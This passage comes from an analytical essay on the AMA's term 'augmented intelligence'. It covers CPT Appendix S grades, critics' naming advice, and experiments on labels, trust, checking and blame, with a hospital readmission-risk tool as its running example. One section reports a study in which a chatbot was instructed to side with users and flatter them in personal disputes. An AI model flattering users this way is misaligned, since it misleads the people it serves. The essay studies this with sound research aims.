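Rehak does not test this, and the example partly favours the AMA. "Assisted driving", like "augmented intelligence", implies that people are still in charge, which is what the driver here needed to know. But "assisted driving" also names the task, so a driver knows what the machine is helping with, whereas a physician who hears "augmented intelligence" could be about to see a risk score, a draft letter or a diagnosis.

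Rehak is also suspicious of the related word "enhancement". Transhumanists hope to improve human beings through technology, and Rehak objects that they treat more memory or faster thinking as improvements that everyone must want. The question of whose idea of improvement counts also arises when the AMA describes AI as enhancing physicians' intelligence. A hospital may count a tool as an enhancement if it reduces readmissions, while a physician may care more about having time to talk to patients.

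Rehak suggests replacing "intelligent" with "automated", "decision" or "judgement" with "calculation", and "recognition" with "detection", and dropping "autonomy". In this vocabulary, the hospital has bought an automated calculation of readmission risk, a dull phrase that doesn't suggest the software has judged anyone.

Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, went further. In March 2022 the centre stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work, because Tucker thought that "artificial intelligence" now served mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Its staff would describe each technology as specifically as possible, name the company behind it, and say when corporate or government secrecy prevented them from understanding it. They would always attribute actions to the people who build and use a technology, not to the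 technology. For example, instead of writing that states use AI to check the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits, they would write that states contract with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon Rekognition, a face-matching algorithm.

A hospital that followed these rules would name the vendor of its readmission tool and say that the vendor built it from past patients' records to estimate each inpatient's chance of returning within 30 days. It would also say that hospital managers decided to show physicians only the 40 highest estimates. If the vendor had refused to explain how the software weighs each factor, the hospital would disclose that too. The statement about the managers matters most for the concealment argument because it tells physicians that some estimates are left out and who decided to omit them, so a physician who thinks 40 is too few knows whom to ask.

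These critics' advice on naming doesn't depend on the machines being weak, although some of their claims about the technology are now outdated. Tucker wrote that computers were not yet capable of anything similar to human intelligence, and Rehak that no available method seemed to promise a path to general AI. But a patient has at least as much reason to know what a hospital uses its software for when the software is very capable as when it is weak.

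Bender and Inie give similar advice that is easier to follow. They recommend describing systems by what people use them to do, and asking what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". They reject "helpful assistant", and words such as "co-write" that present a tool as a colleague. Their advice therefore also conflicts with the AMA's other favourite word for AI, "assistive".

### The grades in the AMA's billing codes

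The most developed scheme for classifying medical AI by function comes from the AMA itself. The association maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of more than 11,000 codes, according to the AMA, that American physicians use to report their services to insurers. Appendix S of CPT sorts AI services into three grades: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The panel in charge of the codes accepted the appendix in 2021, when only one code had an AI classification, and has since accepted 43 such codes across the code years 2021 to 2028.

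The panel revised the grades in May 2026. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that applicants and reviewers had found the boundaries unclear, especially the one between assistive and augmentative. The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) had classified a service by "the work performed by the machine", whereas the current *CPT Appendix S* classifies software by its output and the role of that output in care.

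| Grade | What the machine did (2025 text) | What the software produces (current text) | Example in the 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detected clinically relevant data, without analysis or conclusions | Clinically relevant data, with no derived score, index or classification and no interpretation | Assessment of the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram |
| Augmentative | Analysed or quantified data to give clinically meaningful output | A score, index or classification different in kind from the input, with no independent interpretation | Estimate of coronary fractional flow reserve, a measure of blood flow to the heart |
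| Autonomous | Interpreted data and reached clinically meaningful conclusions independently | Derived measures plus a definitive diagnosis or a specific recommendation for care, which the software may also carry out | Retinal imaging |

The autonomous grade has three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or an intervention, and a physician or other qualified professional must accept or reject it. At Level II the professional has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for instance after an alert. At Level III the software starts the action, which continues unless the professional intervenes.

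The readmission tool is augmentative under the current text because its estimate differs in kind from the diagnoses and test results that go into it, and the AMA lists risk scores among augmentative outputs. A score must do more than add up or average its inputs, and an applicant must document that it contributes to patient management. The applicant should show that the score agrees with an equivalent measure clinicians already use or, if the score is new, test its effect on how clinicians manage patients. A hospital doesn't need a code just to run such a tool, so here the grade only describes it.

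Displaying "arrange a nurse's call within two days" beside a name would change that grade to autonomous at Level I, because the tool would be recommending a specific intervention. If the tool booked the call unless the physician cancelled, it would reach Level II.

The AMA can classify a tool as autonomous even though a physician approves every action it proposes. The AMA explains that "automatically" refers only to how the software gets from input to output. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group that drafted the scheme, said that autonomous devices would still be "under the judgment of the prudent physician". But a tool that recommends while a physician decides is what most people would call augmented intelligence. A vendor could truthfully use that name for a product that the AMA's own code set classifies as autonomous.

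The AMA therefore gives two similar words different meanings, using "augmented intelligence" for the whole field and "augmentative" for the middle of three grades. The middle grade also guarantees less human involvement than it used to. The 2025 text required a physician or other qualified professional to interpret and report the output of both assistive and augmentative software, but the current text requires this only for assistive software. For augmentative software, the AMA says existing codes typically capture the physician's work, because the score may be just one piece of data in a consultation.

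A physician still learns much more from Appendix S than from the word "augmented", because the appendix distinguishes a tool that calculates a score from one that recommends treatment. However, it classifies software by its output without accounting for what the software omits, so the readmission tool is augmentative whether it displays 400 names or 40.

The role of an output can also be hard to grade. The Houston lung-disease app looks augmentative because it produced a score, but the hospital tied care to that score, so a high score worked much like a recommendation. One reviewer might grade the app by the score it showed and another by the care plan tied to that score.

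### Length, gaming and the label at the entrance

Functional descriptions are long. Tucker's example replaces the five-word sentence "face recognition uses artificial intelligence" with one of fifteen words. Tucker also allows writers to send readers elsewhere when a full explanation would interrupt an argument. Rehak accepts that replacing the whole vocabulary is unrealistic, and asks for care mainly in journalism, political hearings and interdisciplinary work. Bender and Inie admit that technical descriptions mean little to the average user.

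This is a small problem for a single product, since "readmission-risk score" fits on any screen. It is a larger one for a policy that has to cover thousands of products, or for a chatbot with no single function. A physician may use the same chatbot to summarise a record and to suggest a diagnosis. Bender and Inie would name each use, which is accurate, but a vendor can't print every possible use on the product. General rules will still need a general term, and "artificial intelligence" is the one most people already know.

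Where payment depends on functional grades, developers also have a reason to describe their software in whatever way earns the most convenient grade. CPT codes for AI services have made it easier to get paid by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, according to the HLC's *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services*.

Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026) identifies a place where they might do so. The post is mostly two chatbots' reviews of the new text, but anyone can check the objection against the AMA's wording. The AMA allows assistive outputs to include the phrase "risk for" but puts "risk scores" in the augmentative grade. A vendor could make the readmission tool display "at risk for readmission" and apply for the lower grade, which doesn't require proof that the output contributes to patient management.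 If the tool displayed "31%" instead, the same model would belong in the higher grade.

The AMA could answer that "at risk" is itself a classification, and that the assistive grade excludes classification. That reading is sensible, but it leaves "risk for" with little meaning in the definition of assistive software. The chatbots' reviews recommend a sequence of yes-or-no questions instead of prose. AMA managers said at a webinar in April 2026 they might someday test the grades on sample codes or draw up a flow chart, according to the Bruce Document Blog (2026).

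The AMA tells applicants to consult Appendix S if their service uses AI, but deliberately leaves "AI" undefined, arguing that no service needs the term to describe its clinical use. Discoveries in Health Policy describes a hypothetical case in which an applicant says its service isn't AI and the panel disagrees over whether it is. Appendix S's grades can't settle the disagreement, because they apply only once the panel has agreed on the label. The AMA could remove the problem by applying the appendix to all software that produces clinical outputs, whatever its makers call it.

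Despite these faults, a grade that vendors can game is better than the name "augmented intelligence", which any company can print on a brochure without meeting a test. An applicant for the augmentative grade has to persuade a panel that the software's output is clinically meaningful. For individual products, then, the critics who would name the function have the stronger case, provided that the description says what the software leaves out as well as what it shows. The readmission tool needs only a plain title, "readmission-risk score", and a line above the list stating that it shows 40 of 400 inpatients.

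## Whether the name changes how far people trust the system

Supporters hope the word "augmented" will reassure people, and critics fear it will reassure them too much. The word could change people's attitudes to the technology, how much they say they trust its output, or how carefully they check that output before acting on it. Human oversight depends mainly on the checking, which may not match people's attitudes. A physician who resents the readmission tool might still approve its list unread on a busy morning, while a colleague who admires it might open ten extra records every day.

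Most experiments measure attitudes or stated trust, because a questionnaire can capture them. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) describes two questions that Hoffman and colleagues drew from earlier trust scales: whether people trust a machine's outputs, and whether they would follow its advice. The second is closer to behaviour, but people answering it are still predicting what they would do.

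### "Artificial" and "augmented" at Mayo Clinic

In the most direct test, *What's in a name?*, Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020) surveyed staff at three primary care clinics and a 250-bed hospital in Mayo Clinic's regional system during a pilot of two decision-support tools. One tool, like the one in the example, identified inpatients at high risk of readmission. The other identified outpatients with diabetes whose blood sugar might get out of control. The researchers randomly assigned staff to answer six questions about either "artificial intelligence" or "augmented human intelligence", Mayo's preferred term. Staff rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed, for example, that the technology excited them or that it would make their jobs obsolete.

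Ninety-three people answered (41% of those invited), and only 20 of them were physicians. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.04 to 0.22 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was that staff who read "augmented human intelligence" agreed slightly more that it would not understand their job well enough to help, the opposite of what the term's supporters hoped.

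How much this result rules out depends on the survey's power, the chance that it would detect a difference of a given size if one existed. Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculated a power of 0.95 for gaps in the average answer larger than 0.8 points, which is most of the distance from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree". The survey would therefore miss a gap of about that size one time in twenty. On the same assumptions, it would miss a gap of 0.65 points about one time in five and a gap of 0.3 points about three times in four.

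A large effect on these answers is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. The researchers considered gaps of less than one point to have little practical significance, which is a high threshold. If a third of the staff moved from "neither" to "agree", the average would rise by only a third of a point, but a hospital introducing a new tool might care about that change.

The setting may also have hidden an effect. An earlier survey of the staff had used "artificial intelligence", and the project's first presentations had called the technology "predictive analytics" or "cognitive computing". About 40% of each group did not report being familiar with the technology under the name they were given. Only three people in each group agreed that the technology would make their job obsolete, so there was little fear to reduce, and this survey is a weak test of IBM's hope that talk of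 augmentation would ease such fears.

All six questions concerned familiarity, use or attitudes. The researchers did not ask whether staff trusted a particular risk score or observe whether anyone checked one. They concluded that other considerations could decide which term to use, and kept Mayo's. A hospital that preferred "artificial" could use the same result to justify its choice.

### Expectations of a "decision support system"

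Critics who would name systems for what they do need a different comparison, between "artificial intelligence" and a plainer term. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten terms, not including "augmented intelligence", on 397 people, most of them in Britain. Each person saw one term, with no description of the system, and rated the kind of system it referred to. People rated a "decision support system" as less complex and less competent than "artificial intelligence", which fits Bender and Inie's warning that the familiar term oversells the technology. The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in rated competence.

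The same participants then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including making medical diagnoses and evaluating X-rays. No term produced ratings significantly different from those for "artificial intelligence". Ratings varied far more by task. On a five-point scale, those for predicting the weather were almost two points higher than those for diagnosing mental illness.

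Langer and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison with humans may lead people to treat every term as "not a human". Another possibility is that people rely on a name mainly when they know nothing else about the system. A physician who opens the readmission list sees patients, scores and reasons, so the name may affect the physician's trust less than it affects trust in a survey.

Their other experiment, with 622 people, did find effects on trust. Participants read about a system that either assigned maintenance work to an employee called Chris or evaluated his calls with customers. Overall, they trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". But they trusted the "statistical model" most for evaluating Chris and least for assigning his work, so whether a name raises or lowers trust may depend on the task.

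This experiment provides little evidence about decision support, because every participant read that the system decided "autonomously without human intervention". The researchers had also shortened their list of terms by having a language model group those with similar meanings. It grouped "decision support system" with "automated system", and they kept only "automated system". That was reasonable for their purposes, but the dispute over augmentation is about the difference between those two terms.

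Longer descriptions give similarly mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two health apps. They described one product in each pair in humanlike terms, as something that knows, chooses or tells, and the other in plain technical language. Asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a difference that could be due to chance. People preferred humanlike descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants, but in one round of the study they preferred plain descriptions of drones.

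This study, which Bender and Inie both worked on, doesn't support the general worry that humanlike language makes people trust software more. It also showed a drawback of the plain language they recommend. One product, an email assistant called Cameron, was described as "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and by "automatic pattern matching" in the other. A participant who read the plain version said they would trust Cameron with personal data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that Cameron was meant to be AI.

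A patient who wants to know whether AI helped plan their discharge could misread "readmission-risk score" in the same way. The hospital could avoid this by adding "calculated by AI" to the title. The study can't show how people would treat either version of a real product, because participants only chose between short sales pitches.

A name that praises the system may also have little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI*, a vignette experiment on cars, calling the technology "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" did not significantly change people's confidence in using it or how much they blamed it.

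*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* concluded that, contrary to the original prediction, calling the AI "trustworthy", the more humanlike word, did not increase people's confidence in it.

### Trust after a mistake

A system's name might matter more after users have seen the system make a mistake. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, asked 286 people to predict college students' grades over 12 rounds with the help of software forecasts. They told half the participants that the forecasts came from an "AI" system and half that they came from an "algorithmic" system, though everyone saw the same numbers. The forecasts were close to perfect except in round six, when they were off by more than 20%. After that error, participants' confidence averaged 67 out of 100 for the "AI" system and 57 for the "algorithmic"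 one.

Experiments with price forecasts produced smaller gaps. Among people predicting stock prices, confidence after the error was 66 for "AI" and 59 for "algorithmic". For cryptocurrencies, which are harder to predict, the gap was only two points and could have been chance. In another stock experiment, with 561 people, the figures were 65 and 60.

Candrian and Scherer think people expect a system with fixed rules to repeat its mistakes, but expect a learning system to improve. Participants considered a similar error more likely from the "algorithmic" system. When the researchers explained why the error had happened, trust in that system recovered faster, but the explanation made no difference to trust in "AI".

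However, participants also read a short description of their system, which said that it either learned from data or followed rules. They may have reacted to this description, as Candrian and Scherer acknowledge. A hospital might get the same effect by changing how it explains its readmission tool, whatever name it uses.

These results still count against the idea that "artificial intelligence" works as a warning, since people forgave "AI" more readily than an "algorithm". Forgiveness was sensible in the experiments because the forecasts became nearly perfect again. But many readmission models don't change between updates, so a physician would be wrong to forgive one on the assumption that it has learned from last week's mistake.

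### What patients make of "AI"

Patients rarely see the name on a physician's screen, but they may learn that the physician uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. Some didn't mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The doctors scored 3.88 out of 5 for trustworthiness when the advertisement didn't mention AI, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it did. Willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 when the doctor used AI for administration, and to about 3.15 when the doctor used it for diagnosis or treatment.

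The differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. Even AI for paperwork made the doctor seem less competent and less empathetic, which suggests that people reacted more to the mention of AI than to what it would do.

*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty among 1,030 American adults. The experiment compared advertisements for doctors who said they used AI with advertisements for doctors who said they never did. People were less willing to follow treatment plans from the doctors who used AI and more inclined to seek a second opinion. Every advertisement mentioned AI, so some of this gap may come from the appeal of a doctor who promises never to use it.

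In two earlier experiments with 2,280 participants, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, presented identical medical advice as coming from a physician, from AI or from "human + AI", the label closest in meaning to "augmented". People rated the "human + AI" advice as less reliable and less empathetic than the physician's, and they were less willing to follow it. Telling them that a human took part therefore did not remove their doubts about AI. "Augmented intelligence" might do better, but the AMA also shortens it to "AI", so patients would see the same abbreviation that put people off in these experiments.

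People value a clinician's involvement when the alternative is AI alone. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

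| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 percentage points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
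| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

The figure for clinicians supports the AMA's belief that patients want a human involved. But participants learned only that a clinician would be present, not whether the clinician would check the diagnosis. A hospital could gain the same trust with a clinician who accepted everything the software produced. The software's performance could affect trust even more than the clinician's presence, and the word "augmented" doesn't describe how well the software performs.

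Trust also depends on what the clinician does, if the description makes that clear. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026), 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye specialist. In one version, the AI only highlighted features in retinal images. In another, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the physician reviewed. Trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting, 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis and 5.28 with no AI. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

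A second experiment with 570 people varied when the physician saw the AI's output. When the physician saw it alongside the images, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. The gap shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer significant when the physician assessed the images first. Most participants in both experiments were in their twenties, so older patients, who see eye specialists more often, may react differently.

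Schaffernak used "AI" throughout and varied only its function and timing. These changes affected trust in the described consultation, although the type of use made no clear difference in the advertisements. The most likely reason is that a single advertising line gives people little to think about, whereas the description lets them picture what the physician does.

The readmission tool produces its list before a physician weighs in, which is the order people seem to like least. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 American adults about complex diagnoses, 62.8% placed most trust in a physician working alone. Another 26.7% preferred a physician who decided first and then consulted AI, and only 7.8% preferred AI to go first with a physician checking. Asking physicians to nominate patients before they see the list would probably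 reassure more patients than renaming the tool.

### When a label changes opinions but not judgments

Lower trust would help oversight only if it made people less likely to accept bad advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people who had been in a personal dispute. Each discussed the dispute with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the banner above the conversation varied. Some people saw no banner, some saw one stating only that the chatbot was AI and not human, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some of these warnings also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

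The plain statement had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to AI. The explicit warnings reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and made people see the chatbot as less objective. But compared with no banner, the warnings made little difference to how convinced people were that they had been in the right, or to how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

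The experiment does not completely rule out a useful effect. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about. The margins of error for both explicit warnings' effects on people's belief that they were in the right extend slightly past that figure. Still, the warnings changed people's opinions of the chatbot more clearly than their judgment of the dispute.

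These warnings described exactly how a system goes wrong, yet they had little influence. A name contains much less information, so replacing "augmented" with "artificial" seems unlikely to make a physician much more critical. The comparison is imperfect, because a physician reading risk scores has professional training and is not being flattered about a quarrel.

### Whether reviewers check more under one name

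No published experiment appears to test whether reviewers check output more carefully when it is attributed to "artificial intelligence" rather than "augmented intelligence". The closest one compares an "AI tool" with an "AI employee". According to its registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, researchers at Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, planned to plant errors in human-resources and finance documents and count how many of them people found.

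According to Success, a business magazine, the researchers gave 1,261 managers, directors and executives five documents and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. They told some participants that an unnamed AI tool had made the documents, others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had, and the rest that a human colleague called Alex had. Across all 813 responses that the researchers counted as reliable, the differences between the groups were small.

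The name seemed to matter among managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that, in this group, managers reviewing Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less than those reviewing the AI tool's work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors found and doesn't mention this subgroup, so readers could easily mistake the figure for a finding about managers in general. The researchers did not randomly assign companies to treat AI as an employee, so managers at those companies may differ in other ways that explain their reaction to the name.

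In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles, who led the research, points out that the managers who caught fewer errors were also more likely to ask someone else to double-check the work. Less checking therefore did not simply mean more trust. These managers seem to have treated checking as somebody else's job, and they held themselves less accountable for mistakes. A questionnaire about trust could easily have missed this. A humanlike name also doesn't always make people careless, since the managers checked most carefully when they believed a human had done the work.

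It is hard to say which side of this comparison "augmented intelligence" resembles. The AMA describes AI as a tool, but IBM expected it to progress from tool to assistant to collaborator. Physicians might check the readmission tool's list less if they think of the tool as a colleague the hospital has already vetted, or more if the name reminds them that the decision is theirs.

People's reports of their own habits can't establish whether a system's name changes how far they trust it. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 68% said they always verified factual content. Some who called the chatbot a teammate said its answers needed double-checking, as did some who called it a tool. The survey did not assign these names at random or observe anyone checking.

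Researchers could run the missing experiment on old hospital records, without putting patients at risk. They could give each physician the records of 400 patients and the same list of 40 names, titled "augmented intelligence", "artificial intelligence" or "readmission-risk score". The list would leave out several patients at obviously high risk. The researchers would then count how many unlisted patients' records each physician opened and how many of the omitted high-risk patients the physician found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two titles, they would need nearly 400 physicians per title, whereas the Mayo survey had 20 in all.

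## Who is held responsible when an assisted decision goes wrong

Suppose the readmission tool leaves a patient off its list, and she goes home without follow-up care and suffers serious harm that a nurse's phone call would have prevented. The vendor's model had scored her too low, hospital managers had decided to show only 40 names, and the physician never considered her. Her relatives, and perhaps a jury, will judge how responsible the vendor, the managers and the physician each are, and what the system is called may affect their judgment.

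Experiments on this question mostly measure perceived responsibility, which is how much responsibility observers say a person or system bears. Courts decide legal liability by other rules. Both differ from causal responsibility, which is how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome.

### A tool that takes a share of the blame

If people see an assistive system as a mere tool, its user should keep all the responsibility. The user might even bear more than without the system, because a person with better information has less excuse for a mistake. If people instead see the system as a contributor that could have acted differently, some of the responsibility should shift from the user to the system. IBM's guidance that AI of this kind "maintains human responsibility for decisions" fits the first prediction.

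*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested both predictions with short stories about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car had priority. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could give advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The stories varied in whether the assistant was switched on and whether the driver crashed. Each of 746 people read one version and rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, from −100 to 100.

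When the driver crashed, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible if the assistant had been on than if it had been off. Yet they described the assistant as a tool in both cases. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

Calling a system an assistant may not keep all responsibility with the human, because people can agree that a system is only a tool and still blame it. But the driver kept most of the responsibility, with a rating 68 points above the active assistant's, so IBM's phrase is more an exaggeration than a mistake.

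The assistant did better when the driver avoided the crash. In those cases, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, which left the two about equal.

In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI assistant with a non-AI warning device and presented only the story with the crash. They found no significant sharing of responsibility and concluded that sharing occurs only when AI is involved. The two studies support only part of that conclusion. The driver's average rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was on (margin of error about 6 to 29 points), although the fall was not significant in their statistical model. The difference between this fall and the 28-point fall with the AI assistant could easily be chance.

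The ratings of the systems themselves differ much more clearly. Switching on the AI assistant raised its rating by 47 points, while switching on the ordinary device lowered its rating by 14. People seem to give AI some responsibility that they do not give to a plain device, but the studies do not establish that AI relieves the driver of more responsibility than the device does. These were also separate experiments, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

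Longin and colleagues never varied the word "assistant". They doubt that the word explains their results, because people did not treat the talking assistant as more responsible than the vibrating one. That is only indirect evidence, since it shows the effect of giving the assistant a voice, not of calling it an "assistant".

Other studies varied how the AI was described. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* presented an AI system as either a human artist's tool or an artist in its own right, and people assigned the system more responsibility when it was described as an artist. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, some participants read about an AI called Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions, while others read about "the AI" or "the algorithm". Participants then divided responsibility among five parties. The study concluded that people blame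 AI more when they see it as having a mind.

The two experiments suggest that the physician would be left with more of the blame if the readmission tool's name presented it as an instrument than if the name presented it as a colleague. However, both experiments used descriptions that contained much more than a label, and neither compared "augmented" with "artificial".

### When the system does more of the work

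Observers also respond to what a system does. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 people one of three accounts of a legal recommendation that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first account, AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it recommended a decision with reasons, and the human reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation. In the third, AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

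| What the AI did | Human reviewer's responsibility (1 to 7) | AI's responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's rating fell more sharply between the first account and the second, even though the reviewer in the second could still reject everything the AI proposed. The AMA would presumably call that arrangement augmented intelligence. If these ratings are a guide, observers shift responsibility to the machine even when a person has the formal power to overrule it.

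As Liu and Li stress, the experiment cannot show what caused the shift, because the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the reviewer's chances to intervene all changed together from one account to the next. A hospital that gave its physicians more time to check the list would change only their chances to intervene. The participants were also aged 18 to 35 and had no legal expertise, and their ratings combined blame, accountability and views about legal responsibility in a single score.

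*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating one feature, the number of options the human has. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and an AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one. The drone crashed in the last emergency whatever people chose.

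People with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, even though nobody could have prevented the final crash. They may also have been thinking of their own earlier mistakes, but the result suggests a little choice is enough to make people feel responsible. A physician who picks freely from 40 names might therefore feel fully responsible for the selection, although the software had already hidden 360 other patients.

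People with only one option felt less responsible, but they rated the responsibility of the system's developer about the same as the other groups did. The participants were judging themselves in a simulation, so observers of a real accident might be more inclined to blame someone else.

### The moral crumple zone

Using a machine can dilute a person's responsibility for a decision, but it can also leave that person with too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this second risk to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology from criticism.

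One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident mainly as human error.

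In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. That paper finds the same pattern in AI products whose providers disclaim responsibility for harm and rely on a "human in the loop", which shifts liability to users and contractors.

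The operators at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps, and the safety driver did look away. Elish does not argue that they were blameless. She objects that public attention stopped with them and did not reach the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do. She is writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she thinks such perceptions can influence the law.

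Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its operators escaped most of the blame, and patients sued the manufacturer. The operators could not have known the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became widely known.

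The readmission tool resembles both kinds of case. Harm from omitting a patient comes to light slowly, as it did with the Therac-25, which leaves time to examine the model. But physicians can open any patient's record, so, like the operators at Three Mile Island, they appear to have been able to prevent the harm. If a hospital lets physicians overrule AI, as the AMA wants, but doesn't give them time to do so, the main effect may be to make them easier to blame.

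*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Elish's concern. In its four studies, with 1,801 participants, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was AI than when it was a second human. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the human.

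This can be consistent with Longin and colleagues' finding that AI lowered the human's rating, because the two teams made different comparisons. Longin's team compared a driver who had help from AI with a driver who had none, while Nyilasy's compared an AI partner with a human one. AI could well take some responsibility from its user, but less than another person would. Observers might blame the physician less for the omitted patient if a nurse had drawn up the list of 40 patients by hand than if software had.

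Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their result to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as following its instructions and the human as free to question or override the AI, so they looked to the human for an explanation. If that is right, "augmented intelligence" could increase the physician's share of the blame, because the term stresses that the system only assists.

Using AI may also reduce the credit people get for good results more than the blame they get for bad ones. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who published a blog post after only skimming it. If the post was useful, Robin got less credit for producing it with a standard language model than for writing it without AI. The difference was 12 points out of 100 in China, 19 in Britain and 25 in the United States. (A programming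 error spoiled this comparison in the fourth country, Singapore.) If the post was full of harmful disinformation, using the model did not significantly reduce the blame in any of the three countries, and in Britain it added 11 points.

Robin was careless in every version, which may be why using AI was no excuse. A physician who had studied the list carefully might get more sympathy. Still, the driving experiment points the same way, since assistance reduced the driver's responsibility for avoiding a crash more than for having one. A hospital might therefore credit its software for prevented readmissions and hold its physicians accountable for missed ones.

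### Mock jurors and physicians who disagree with AI

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some participants read that AI had found the bleeding, others that AI had missed it too, and others read nothing about AI.

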